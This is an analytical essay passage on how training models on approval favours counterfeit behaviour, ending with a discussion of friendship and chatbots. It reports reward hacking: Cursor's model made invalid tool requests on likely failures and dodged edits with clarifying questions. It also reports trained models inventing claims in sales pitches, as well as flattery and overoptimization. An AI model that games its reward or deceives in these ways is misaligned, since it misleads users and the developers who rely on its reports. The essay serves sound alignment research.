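Cursor's coding model formed this habit while training on approval from real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model as often as every five hours. At first, the company discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model began to make invalid requests on tasks that it was likely to fail. If a real attempt earns +1 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise, its average reward is −0.6, which is worse than the zero from a discarded example. Cursor stopped this by counting the invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying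 questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of conversations with edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than simulated tests do, and that each exploit serves as a bug report. That is true of exploits that somebody notices. Both of these exploits left traces in the company's data, but a false feeling of understanding might not leave any.

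Faking can get harder as tasks do, so difficulty doesn't always favour the counterfeit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated less on the harder of two sets of programming problems, which the paper attributes to successful cheating being more difficult there. Saving effort is also not the only reason models take shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that shortcuts became more common as tasks grew more complex, but also when one model, gpt-5-mini, spent more effort on reasoning. Some of that extra effort may have gone into finding the shortcut. Other training can also keep cheating rare. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that exploits generally increased as tasks required longer chains of steps, but stayed near zero for several models whose training combined reinforcement learning with broader work on safety and helpfulness.

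### Strategies that turn up first

A model can be reinforced only for something it has done, so the order in which strategies first succeed matters. Suppose an honest solution takes five steps, a counterfeit takes only one, and the model gets each step right half the time. An honest attempt then succeeds once in 32 tries on average, and a counterfeit once in two. If the model tries both equally often at first, the counterfeit will probably have received several rewards before the honest method receives one. Each reward makes the model try the counterfeit more often and the honest method less often, so an early lead can grow even if both methods would eventually receive equal approval.

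Some direct evidence suggests that counterfeits take less reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a score called TRACE, which is high when a model can earn its reward with little reasoning. When a small model began to exploit a loophole during training, its TRACE score rose sharply along with its reward. In a comparison model that did not exploit a loophole, the score stayed flat under one training algorithm and fell under another, which suggests that succeeding without the loophole took more reasoning.

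The easiest counterfeit to produce is not necessarily the first that a model finds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave judges various known biases and recorded when models began to exploit them. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training, and tended to begin earlier when the biased feature often appeared in good answers. If a judge favors confident answers and good answers tend to be confident, a model will encounter the bias while producing good answers. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when coding models will begin to cheat, found that a model that cheats more at the outset does not necessarily start cheating in half its attempts any sooner.

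Once counterfeits are common, reinforcement can spread them quickly. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model received rewards from an automatic judge that accepted some wrong answers. After training on only 320 sampled answers, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong before training, so the experiment doesn't show how a rare counterfeit becomes common.

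### Room for more attempts

In the worked example, a system with a fixed 20 minutes can make one honest attempt, which earns 0.6 approvals on average, or ten counterfeits, which earn 7. Improving the honest method helps much less here than it did in the table. Even if every honest attempt won approval, the system would earn only 1 approval in that time, and an honest attempt would have to take less than three minutes to match the counterfeits. This is by far the largest gap in the example, but it arises only if finishing early lets the system start another task that also earns approval.

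Ordinary training of language models often removes that advantage. The model gives a set number of answers to each request, and the algorithm compares their scores, so answering quickly doesn't bring the model more requests. The advantage returns when an agent works through a queue of tasks for a fixed period and the developer rewards the total. It also returns when a company chooses between two tutoring systems by the number of satisfied pupils per dollar. In that case the company does the selecting, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

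Large training systems can create a similar effect by accident. To avoid leaving computers idle, many start training on finished attempts while longer ones are still running. If half of the attempts take 2 minutes and half take 20, the first batches contain only the short ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that this can create a false link between length and reward. It recommends building up a stock of finished attempts before training begins and drawing each batch from every range of lengths. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that can discard some of the short attempts that come back first. The distortion mainly affects early batches, because the long attempts eventually arrive, but it could still matter if a low-effort habit gained its lead in those batches.

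### Selling a product that cannot change

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for approval with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters who chose between two messages. The simplest method fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each message. A separate model then checked the messages for deception and other harms.

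These results are for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
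| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs, so the trade-off looks neater than it was. In the run with the 6.3% sales increase, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but invented figures in election speeches showed no average change.

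The sales task also left little room for honest improvement. The model received a fixed product description and had to write one paragraph that would sell the product while staying true to the description. It could not make the product better or cheaper, but it could write more clearly or pick out the true features that customers cared about. After that, exaggeration was one of the few ways left to make the pitch more appealing. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, which the description didn't mention. A real seller could have checked the material or switched to silicone.

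For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence that approval favours low-effort behaviour. A false sentence about a watch case takes a model about as much effort as a true one, and each product got the same number of pitches. The experiment tests whether selection for approval allows false claims when the audience cannot check them, and it usually did. But deception can explain little of the success in sales. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained, unless the checking model missed a great many misleading pitches. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better phrasing. The gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices. El and Zou note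 that real users may also know facts from elsewhere and penalize made-up claims, which their simulated audience had little means of doing.

### Whether the system has to want approval

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a reward mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. He concluded that a system trained with rewards probably won't come to seek reward for its own sake, though many people assume it will. His argument challenges the idea that a system trained on approval works out the easiest way to please its judge. If someone presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's tendency to notice and pick up rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no inclination to press it.

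Turner argued that training can select for systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems that seek reward. Evolution, for example, selected for spreading genes but did not produce creatures whose main aim is to spread them. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal that happens to be the one red object in the room, training favours a robot that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks reward.

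This objection doesn't rule out the drift towards counterfeits, which needs only the strengthening that Turner describes. If warm reassurance gets higher scores than careful advice, training strengthens whatever produced the reassurance, even if the system doesn't know that anyone is rating it. The broken tool requests at Cursor are an example. Jackson and colleagues write that the model made them deliberately, but training could have produced them without any such intention. It penalized honest attempts that failed but not broken requests, which is enough to make broken requests relatively more common.

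Whether a system seeks approval or has only learned habits affects what happens when the judge changes. A system with a habit of reassurance may go on reassuring people after this stops winning approval, at least until further training weakens the habit. A system that seeks approval would look for whatever the new judge likes, including counterfeits that nobody has yet rewarded. Turner's essay addresses methods in which rewards adjust behaviour directly, such as the standard algorithms for RLHF. The discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Before trying any strategy, a system that plans by predicting rewards could compare how much effort each one would take.

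Turner's essay weakens the fourth step of the argument, which holds that approval training favours whatever earns approval at the least cost. Mathematical guarantees that training will find the best-rewarded behaviour require conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as thorough exploration. Turner compares this to drugs, which may be extremely rewarding but don't become a habit for someone who never tries them. Training therefore favours the better-rewarded of the strategies that a model tries, and it may never reach the one with the lowest cost. A counterfeit that the model never produces earns no reward, so the drift towards counterfeits depends on how often the model produces them before approval training begins.

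## How behaviour that is rare in the training data can take over

A counterfeit can be rare in human writing or rare among the answers that judges have rated, and these two kinds of rarity have opposite effects on how much danger it poses.

The reference model is the language model before approval training. It learned to write from human text, so it seldom writes in ways that people seldom do. When the rare behaviour is a counterfeit, this protects people, because approval training has few examples of it to reinforce. But if judges have seldom rated the behaviour, the reward model has had few chances to learn to give it a low score, and may score it highly by mistake.

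Suppose that once in a million responses, a tutoring model sets a quiz whose questions give away their own answers. The model rarely writes such quizzes because textbooks rarely contain them. But if no annotator saw one, the reward model may have learned only that people like quizzes that pupils get right, and may score this one above an honest quiz. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says more generally that a reward model may accurately predict ratings for the kinds of responses that annotators saw and still be unreliable for the kinds that training moves towards.

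### The odds under a KL penalty

Developers usually limit how far a model can move from its reference model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives answer $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the trained model does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries, the two are $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, apart.

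A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ subtracts this distance from the average reward $r$, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best possible result of such training:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

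$$\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Dividing the probability of a counterfeit $c$ by that of a genuine answer $g$ removes $Z$ and leaves the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi^*(g)} = \frac{\pi_0(c)}{\pi_0(g)} \times e^{(r(c) - r(g))/\beta}.$$

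The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. The table starts with a counterfeit that the reference model produces once in a million answers. Its last column uses the 0.19 gap from the earlier example, which compared a 20-minute honest attempt with a 2-minute counterfeit.

| Reward gap divided by β | Odds of counterfeit to genuine | Share of counterfeits | β if the gap is 0.19 |
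|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.015% | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.019 |
| 13.8 | 1 | 50% | 0.014 |
| 20 | 485 | 99.8% | 0.0095 |

The counterfeit becomes the more common answer only when the penalty $\beta$ falls below about 0.014, and the change around that point is abrupt. Halving $\beta$ from 0.019 to 0.0095 raises the counterfeit's share from one answer in 46 to nearly all answers, so a developer who lowers the penalty in large steps may get little warning.

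Rarity protects less than one might expect because it enters the calculation through a logarithm. If a counterfeit's starting probability is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the ratio needed for even odds rises only from 13.8 to 20.7. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model supplies the prior belief and the reward supplies the evidence. Enough evidence can overturn any nonzero prior, even if that evidence comes from an error in the reward model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls the reweighting "exponential tilting" and finds that it can amplify a learned reward's errors when that reward is misaligned with true quality.

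The formula describes the best result that training could reach, which real training will miss if it never discovers the counterfeit.

### Picking the best of many samples

Some developers skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-$n$ sampling. The reference model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A behaviour with probability $p$ appears at least once with probability

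$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour occurs in one in a million answers, it has a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 sampled answers and a 63% chance among 1,000,000. If the user is shown the answer the reward model scores highest, and it scores this behaviour above everything else, the user has the same chances of seeing it. Picking the best of $n$ answers makes a behaviour at most $n$ times as common, so with 1,000 samples the user sees a one-in-a-million counterfeit at most one time in a thousand.

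The same arithmetic gives the chance that reinforcement learning will come across a rare counterfeit. If the counterfeit appears on average once in a million answers, a training run that samples a million answers has a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and training can then reinforce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses similar reasoning to forecast how the risk of a rare behaviour grows as a model in use answers more queries.

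### When more optimization makes answers worse

Overoptimization is training or selection that keeps raising the measured reward after true quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked its gold score.

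The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model and differ between the two methods. In the curve for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the peak gain is 1.25 and comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, because best-of-$n$ moves the model

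$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats from its starting point. At 60,000 samples, the gain has slipped to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from results with up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000, which makes it more than a convenient summary of old data.

Bigger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference to when gold scores began to fall. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

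Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose that longer answers were always better among the rated examples. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then pushes the language model towards answers longer than any the judges rated, even though the extra words no longer help.

But the experiment leaves out many of the counterfeits that matter most here. It measures the difference between a reward model and the gold judge it imitates, and it treats that judge as always right, so a counterfeit that fools the judge counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation, and mention annotators who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. With real users, approval could keep rising while people understood less and less.

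Human raters are good at catching crude failures. When Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize text in 2020, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell as optimization went on. The most heavily optimized summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". The reward model scored these summaries highly, but human readers would easily see that they were badly written.

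### Newer measurements

Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

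Many developers now use rubrics, lists of criteria that a model checks each answer against. In an experiment on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score and the gold score rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

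Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how much optimization a given number of ratings can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of rated comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

In the paper's model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent random draw from a bell curve. Developers therefore learn nothing about answers that were never compared, and the expected quality of those answers is just the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, no method can do better on average than choosing the best of those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, which is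 where $\sqrt{\log M}$ comes from. The limit $\sqrt{K}$ applies because a trained model that stays near its starting point cannot concentrate on the few best answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, although a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. If the rule holds exactly, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

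The rule also suggests that developers should let $K$ grow no faster than $\log M$. For 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6 nats. If all of that change went towards one counterfeit, it could raise the counterfeit from one answer in a million to about 93% of answers. A limit that suits the amount of data can therefore still allow a takeover if the reward model scores the counterfeit highest. The theory also assumes independent draws, whereas real reward models extend patterns such as "longer is better" to answers that nobody has compared. This helps them score good new answers highly, but it also leads them to overrate new counterfeits.

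### Ways to keep the optimizer close to home

The KL penalty is the most common defence, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance, runs with a penalty had no higher gold scores than runs without one, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen distance. Either way, developers have to know when to stop, and they can't tell this from the training score.

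Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented it as more error-tolerant than an agent that maximizes its expected score. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible answers by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, such as the top 0.1%. No answer can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With $q$ at 0.1%, a one-in-a-million counterfeit can therefore rise to one in a thousand at most, whatever its score.

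Picking from the top 0.1% of answers protects against rare counterfeits far better than a KL limit of the same size. It moves the model 6.9 nats from its starting point. Suppose a developer instead allows any change within 6.9 nats, and the counterfeit scores higher than all other answers, which score equally. The best-scoring model within the limit then produces the counterfeit about 55% of the time. This happens because a KL limit restricts the average change over all answers, so the model can use nearly all of the allowed change to make one answer more likely.

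The quantilizer also limits excellent answers. A brilliant explanation that the reference model would write once in a million tries stays as rare as the counterfeit. The limit also doesn't protect against anything common. If 1% of the reference model's answers contain a trick that the reward model scores highly, every answer in the top 0.1% may contain it.

Other defences try to make the reward model less confident about unfamiliar answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-$n$ is vulnerable to reward hacking when $n$ is large. It offers an alternative that treats uncertain scores pessimistically and provably does not get worse as the number of samples grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges methods by how often their answers win comparisons. Best-of-$n$ is also vulnerable to reward hacking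 by that standard, but a simple variant provably removes the problem.

Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes, so that strange answers do not stay unrated for long. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test. New ratings help only with counterfeits that judges recognize. If annotators like the quiz that gives away its answers, each new batch of ratings will train the reward model to score it higher.

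### Rare errors of enormous size

A KL penalty can fail in another way if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and examines how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, but in a heavy-tailed one their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

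Suppose that errors of at least size $t$ have probability $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. A model can make them more common and gain about 10 in average reward in either of these ways:

| Size of error | Original frequency | New frequency | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

The larger error brings the same gain at much less distance from the reference model, because the model needs to make it so rarely. With ever larger errors, a model can earn unlimited reward while moving almost no distance. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It is catastrophic because the model ends up no more truly useful than it was before training. In the second row, the counterfeit accounts for the gain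 in reward even though the model behaves like the reference model in all but one answer in 100,000.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, the outcome is much better. Loosening the penalty then lets true usefulness grow without limit, provided it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open reward models gave to random text and the scores one of them gave to a chatbot's answers. Most of these sets of scores looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get extreme scores. The best result was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have added more than 13 nats of divergence from the original model while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

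These tests suggest that the reward models tested did not have this problem, but they provide little evidence about other reward models. Limiting the reward also prevents the problem, because if approval can only range from 0 to 1, no single answer can earn a million points. But an ordinary takeover can still happen. In the earlier example, it needs a gap of only 0.19 and a weak enough penalty. As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, errors in real reward models are probably not independent of usefulness, so their reassuring result for light tails may not apply.

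### Behaviour that no human showed

So far, we have used a counterfeit's frequency in human writing to estimate its probability under the reference model, but the two can differ. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained to imitate people must assign some probability to things it has never seen them do, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. This applies especially to new situations and to simple behaviours. Reinforcement learning can then steer the model towards those behaviours. For an idealized imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, a model can get almost the highest possible reward while staying within a modest KL limit. The limit required depends on how briefly the event and the reward can be described, not directly on the amount of human data.

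An experiment tested for a similar effect in a real model. Mixtral, a language model without approval training, played a student, and a trained copy played the teacher. The teacher's reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Empty replies took up so little space that more replies fitted into the conversation, each earning another 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

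Most of the distance from the reference model came from the first few silences. Once the conversation had gone quiet, the reference model gave more silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no distance. A small average penalty per word can therefore fail to prevent a lasting change, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers consider the total for the whole conversation. A different model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

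A 10-nat limit on divergence from the reference model still lets a trained model always do something the reference model did about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the reference model gave silence a higher probability than human behaviour justified. The experiment is small, though, and its reward came from a classifier that would be an odd substitute for human approval. They also say that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure described in their proof.

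One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each behaviour the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of the human demonstrator, and asks for help when those models disagree. A limit on KL divergence from this imitator would be at least as strict as a limit on divergence from the real person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Familiar counterfeits

The claim that approval pulls a system towards counterfeits "even when they are rare in its training data" applies only to some counterfeits, because many are common in the human text used for training. That text contains many examples of people flattering their friends and bosses, pupils using study guides to memorize exam phrases they will forget by the summer, and politicians and executives putting their names to books that someone else wrote.

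The reference model protects much less against familiar counterfeits. The next table shows the penalty below which counterfeits outnumber genuine answers, with the reward gap still at 0.19.

| Counterfeits before approval training | Penalty β at which they reach half |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.049 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 1 in a million | 0.014 |

A penalty of 0.03 would keep the last two kinds in the minority but not the first two. Models can already flatter fluently, so a modest preference among judges may be enough to make flattery dominant. Experiments on sycophancy can measure how strongly judges prefer it.

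Familiar behaviour can also spread because of an error in the reward model. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model mistakenly learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, and the language model exploited this. Apologizing was not a new behaviour, since people do it all the time. An error like this is relatively easy to fix, because developers can find plenty of needless apologies for judges to mark down. Flattery may be harder to fix, because the judges themselves may reward it.

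The claim about rarity therefore applies to novel counterfeits, such as a quiz that gives away its own answers. A model is unlikely to produce these at first, but the reward model may not have been trained on any examples of them, and people may not yet know how to recognise them. Once they become common, they also enter human conversation and later training data, so rarity offers less protection against them.

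### Whether human data is protection enough

A more hopeful view is that models trained on human writing start close enough to human values for the reference model to keep them there. Such a model has learned to do tasks roughly as people do them, and approval training only adjusts how often it does one thing rather than another. For instance, chatbots can describe how to bribe or threaten an annotator, but approval training has not led them to do either.

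The arithmetic gives some support to the view that developers can get most of the benefit of approval training without coming near the point where strange behaviour takes over. If ratings run from 0 to 1, the reward gap cannot exceed 1, so any penalty above about 0.072 keeps a one-in-a-million counterfeit in the minority. That penalty still allows useful training, because an answer that scores 0.2 higher than an ordinary one becomes about 16 times as likely relative to it.

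The absence of bribes and threats from chatbots doesn't show that the reference model would keep a strange behaviour from taking over if judges liked it. Annotators have no reason to believe a chatbot's promises or threats, so these would probably earn low ratings even if the model made them often. Invented citations are a better test, because they make an answer look careful and few annotators have time to look them up.

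The hopeful view also assumes that human writing is a good guide to human values. A reference model reflects what people wrote, including the flattery, the exam tricks and the speeches by hidden authors. Staying close to the reference model may prevent a model from falling silent on a nervous student, as the teacher in the experiment did. It gives much less reason to expect the model to tell the woman with the restaurant plan about the rent, since plenty of people in her friend's position would have called it a wonderful idea.

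## Friendship and its imitation

A friend who calls the restaurant plan a wonderful idea may only want to be kind, but whether that makes her a good friend depends on what friendship requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, nearly every philosophical account requires friends to care about each other for the other's own sake. A friend is glad when things go well for the other, is disappointed when they go badly, and will normally help without an ulterior motive. Most accounts also require some form of intimacy and shared activity. The care must be mutual, unlike love, which a person can feel for someone who has never noticed them.

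Aristotle distinguished friendships based on pleasure, on usefulness and on virtue. Most recent philosophers set aside the first two, because someone who helps only for what they get in return doesn't seem to care about the other person for her own sake. If a man brings his manager coffee every morning but stops the day she loses her job, she may reasonably wonder whether he did it only because she was useful to him.

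Philosophers disagree more about intimacy. Some locate it in the secrets that friends tell each other, while others reply that friends need to share what they care about, which may not be secret. According to the encyclopedia, friends also normally trust each other's judgement about what is good for them. If one sees the other harming herself, she ought to step in, other things being equal. On this view, candour is part of friendship, and the woman's friend let her down if she noticed the missing rent increase and praised the plan anyway.

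Some of what people give up for a friendship is clearly incidental to it. If cheap flights let two old friends visit each other for half the price, their friendship is no worse. But caring about someone for her own sake includes being ready to give something up for her, and no invention can remove that. Friends usually have to make such sacrifices only when something goes wrong, and until then it is hard to tell who would make them.

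### Two hundred hours

*How to make friends?* (University of Kansas, 2018) describes two surveys that Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, used to estimate how much time together a friendship takes. In the first, 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months each reported how many hours they had spent with someone they had met since the move, and how close the two had become. In the second, 112 first-year students answered questions about two people they had met in their first two weeks, and did so again four and seven weeks later.

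Hall estimated that a casual friendship takes 40 to 60 hours to form, a friendship 80 to 100 and a close friendship more than 200. The university's wording leaves it unclear whether each figure includes the hours for the previous stage. Hours spent working together counted for less than hours spent joking or playing video games.

These figures are correlations, and people who like each other arrange to meet, so some of the hours probably result from the friendship. Hall found students who spent a third of their waking hours in a month with one good friend, and they can hardly have thought of it as a burden. Some of the time may also be unnecessary, since a host who introduces two guests with the same sense of humour may save them 20 hours of small talk. But a friend has to have been there to know how a particular person behaves when she is tired or has just lost at cards.

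### Friends in bad times

Banks prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, because those who need it most are the least likely to repay. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) argue that our ancestors faced a similar problem. A hunter-gatherer with a broken leg needed help more than ever but had become less likely to return the favour. Companions who helped only as an investment might have left her behind.

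Tooby and Cosmides' proposed solution is to become hard to replace. Suppose one member of a group brings home the most meat, but several others hunt nearly as well. Another member is the only one who speaks the neighbours' dialect. If both fall ill, the group may do more to save the interpreter, even though the hunter contributes more. They expect people to want to be valued as individuals and to look for friends who would miss them. If one person has a large stake in another's survival, the second also has a reason to keep the first alive, so a strong attachment can grow from a small beginning.

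The paradox also explains why friendship is worth faking. It is useful to have someone prosperous think of you as a close friend, and in good times a fair-weather friend may behave much like a devoted one. Tooby and Cosmides call the fair-weather friend a counterfeit, and they call the problem of telling the two apart friendship mimicry. The best evidence is what a friend does when you are in trouble. Tooby and Cosmides measure commitment by how much a person will sacrifice for each unit of benefit to the other.

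Suppose a lift to the hospital is worth 100 to a patient. A neighbour who is driving past anyway gives up 2 to take her, while a friend who gets up at 3 a.m. and crosses the city gives up 40. The ratio of what the helper gives up to what the patient gains is 0.02 for the neighbour and 0.4 for the friend. Both lifts get her to hospital, but she learns very little from the neighbour's lift about what the neighbour would do at 3 a.m. She would learn a lot if the neighbour refused, since helping would have taken so little effort.

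Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people in safe modern societies may stay unsure of their friends for longer, because they have fewer emergencies. Someone may have many warm acquaintances and still feel lonely. Their argument is mostly evolutionary reasoning, and they knew of no experiments that specifically tested the motives they predicted.

They also reject the usual biological definition of altruism, which counts an act as altruistic only if the helper loses something by it. In their view, a theory of altruism should explain why people are built to benefit others at all, whether or not the helper loses anything. This suggests that the drive across the city is evidence of friendship, not what makes someone a friend. If the friend could have cured the patient by pressing a button, she would have been just as good a friend, but the patient would have learned less about her.

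### What a kind message costs

A friend who writes "I'm here whenever you need me" takes on a commitment that may one day mean losing a night's sleep, whereas a chatbot needs about as much computation to write those words as to write an unrelated sentence of the same length. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell in love with an AI system and observed that it "will never get tired" or reply more slowly.

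The time commitment is also one-sided. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening will spend 200 hours with it in less than seven months, which is about as long as Hall estimates a close friendship takes to form. The system gives up nothing, because it can talk to thousands of other people during the same hour. Tooby and Cosmides argue that people have room for only a few friends, so spending time with one means spending less with another. A chatbot has no such limit, so its attention to a user doesn't show that it has chosen her over anyone else.

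Kirk and colleagues expect that as chatbots remember more about their users, the users will increasingly see them as irreplaceable. But in the banker's paradox, a person is protected by being irreplaceable to someone else. The company that runs a chatbot could replace a user with another subscriber, even if she feels that no other chatbot could replace hers.

The earlier inequality assumed that the producer could make at least one genuine item, so a chatbot's friendship may fall outside it rather than being an extreme case of it. Kirk and colleagues write that the friendly behaviour of AI systems is not currently conscious or driven by emotion in the way that human relationships are. If they are right and friendship requires care, a chatbot can't offer genuine friendship, and approval training can't pull it away from doing so. It would then resemble the models that El and Zou trained to sell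 a product they couldn't improve.

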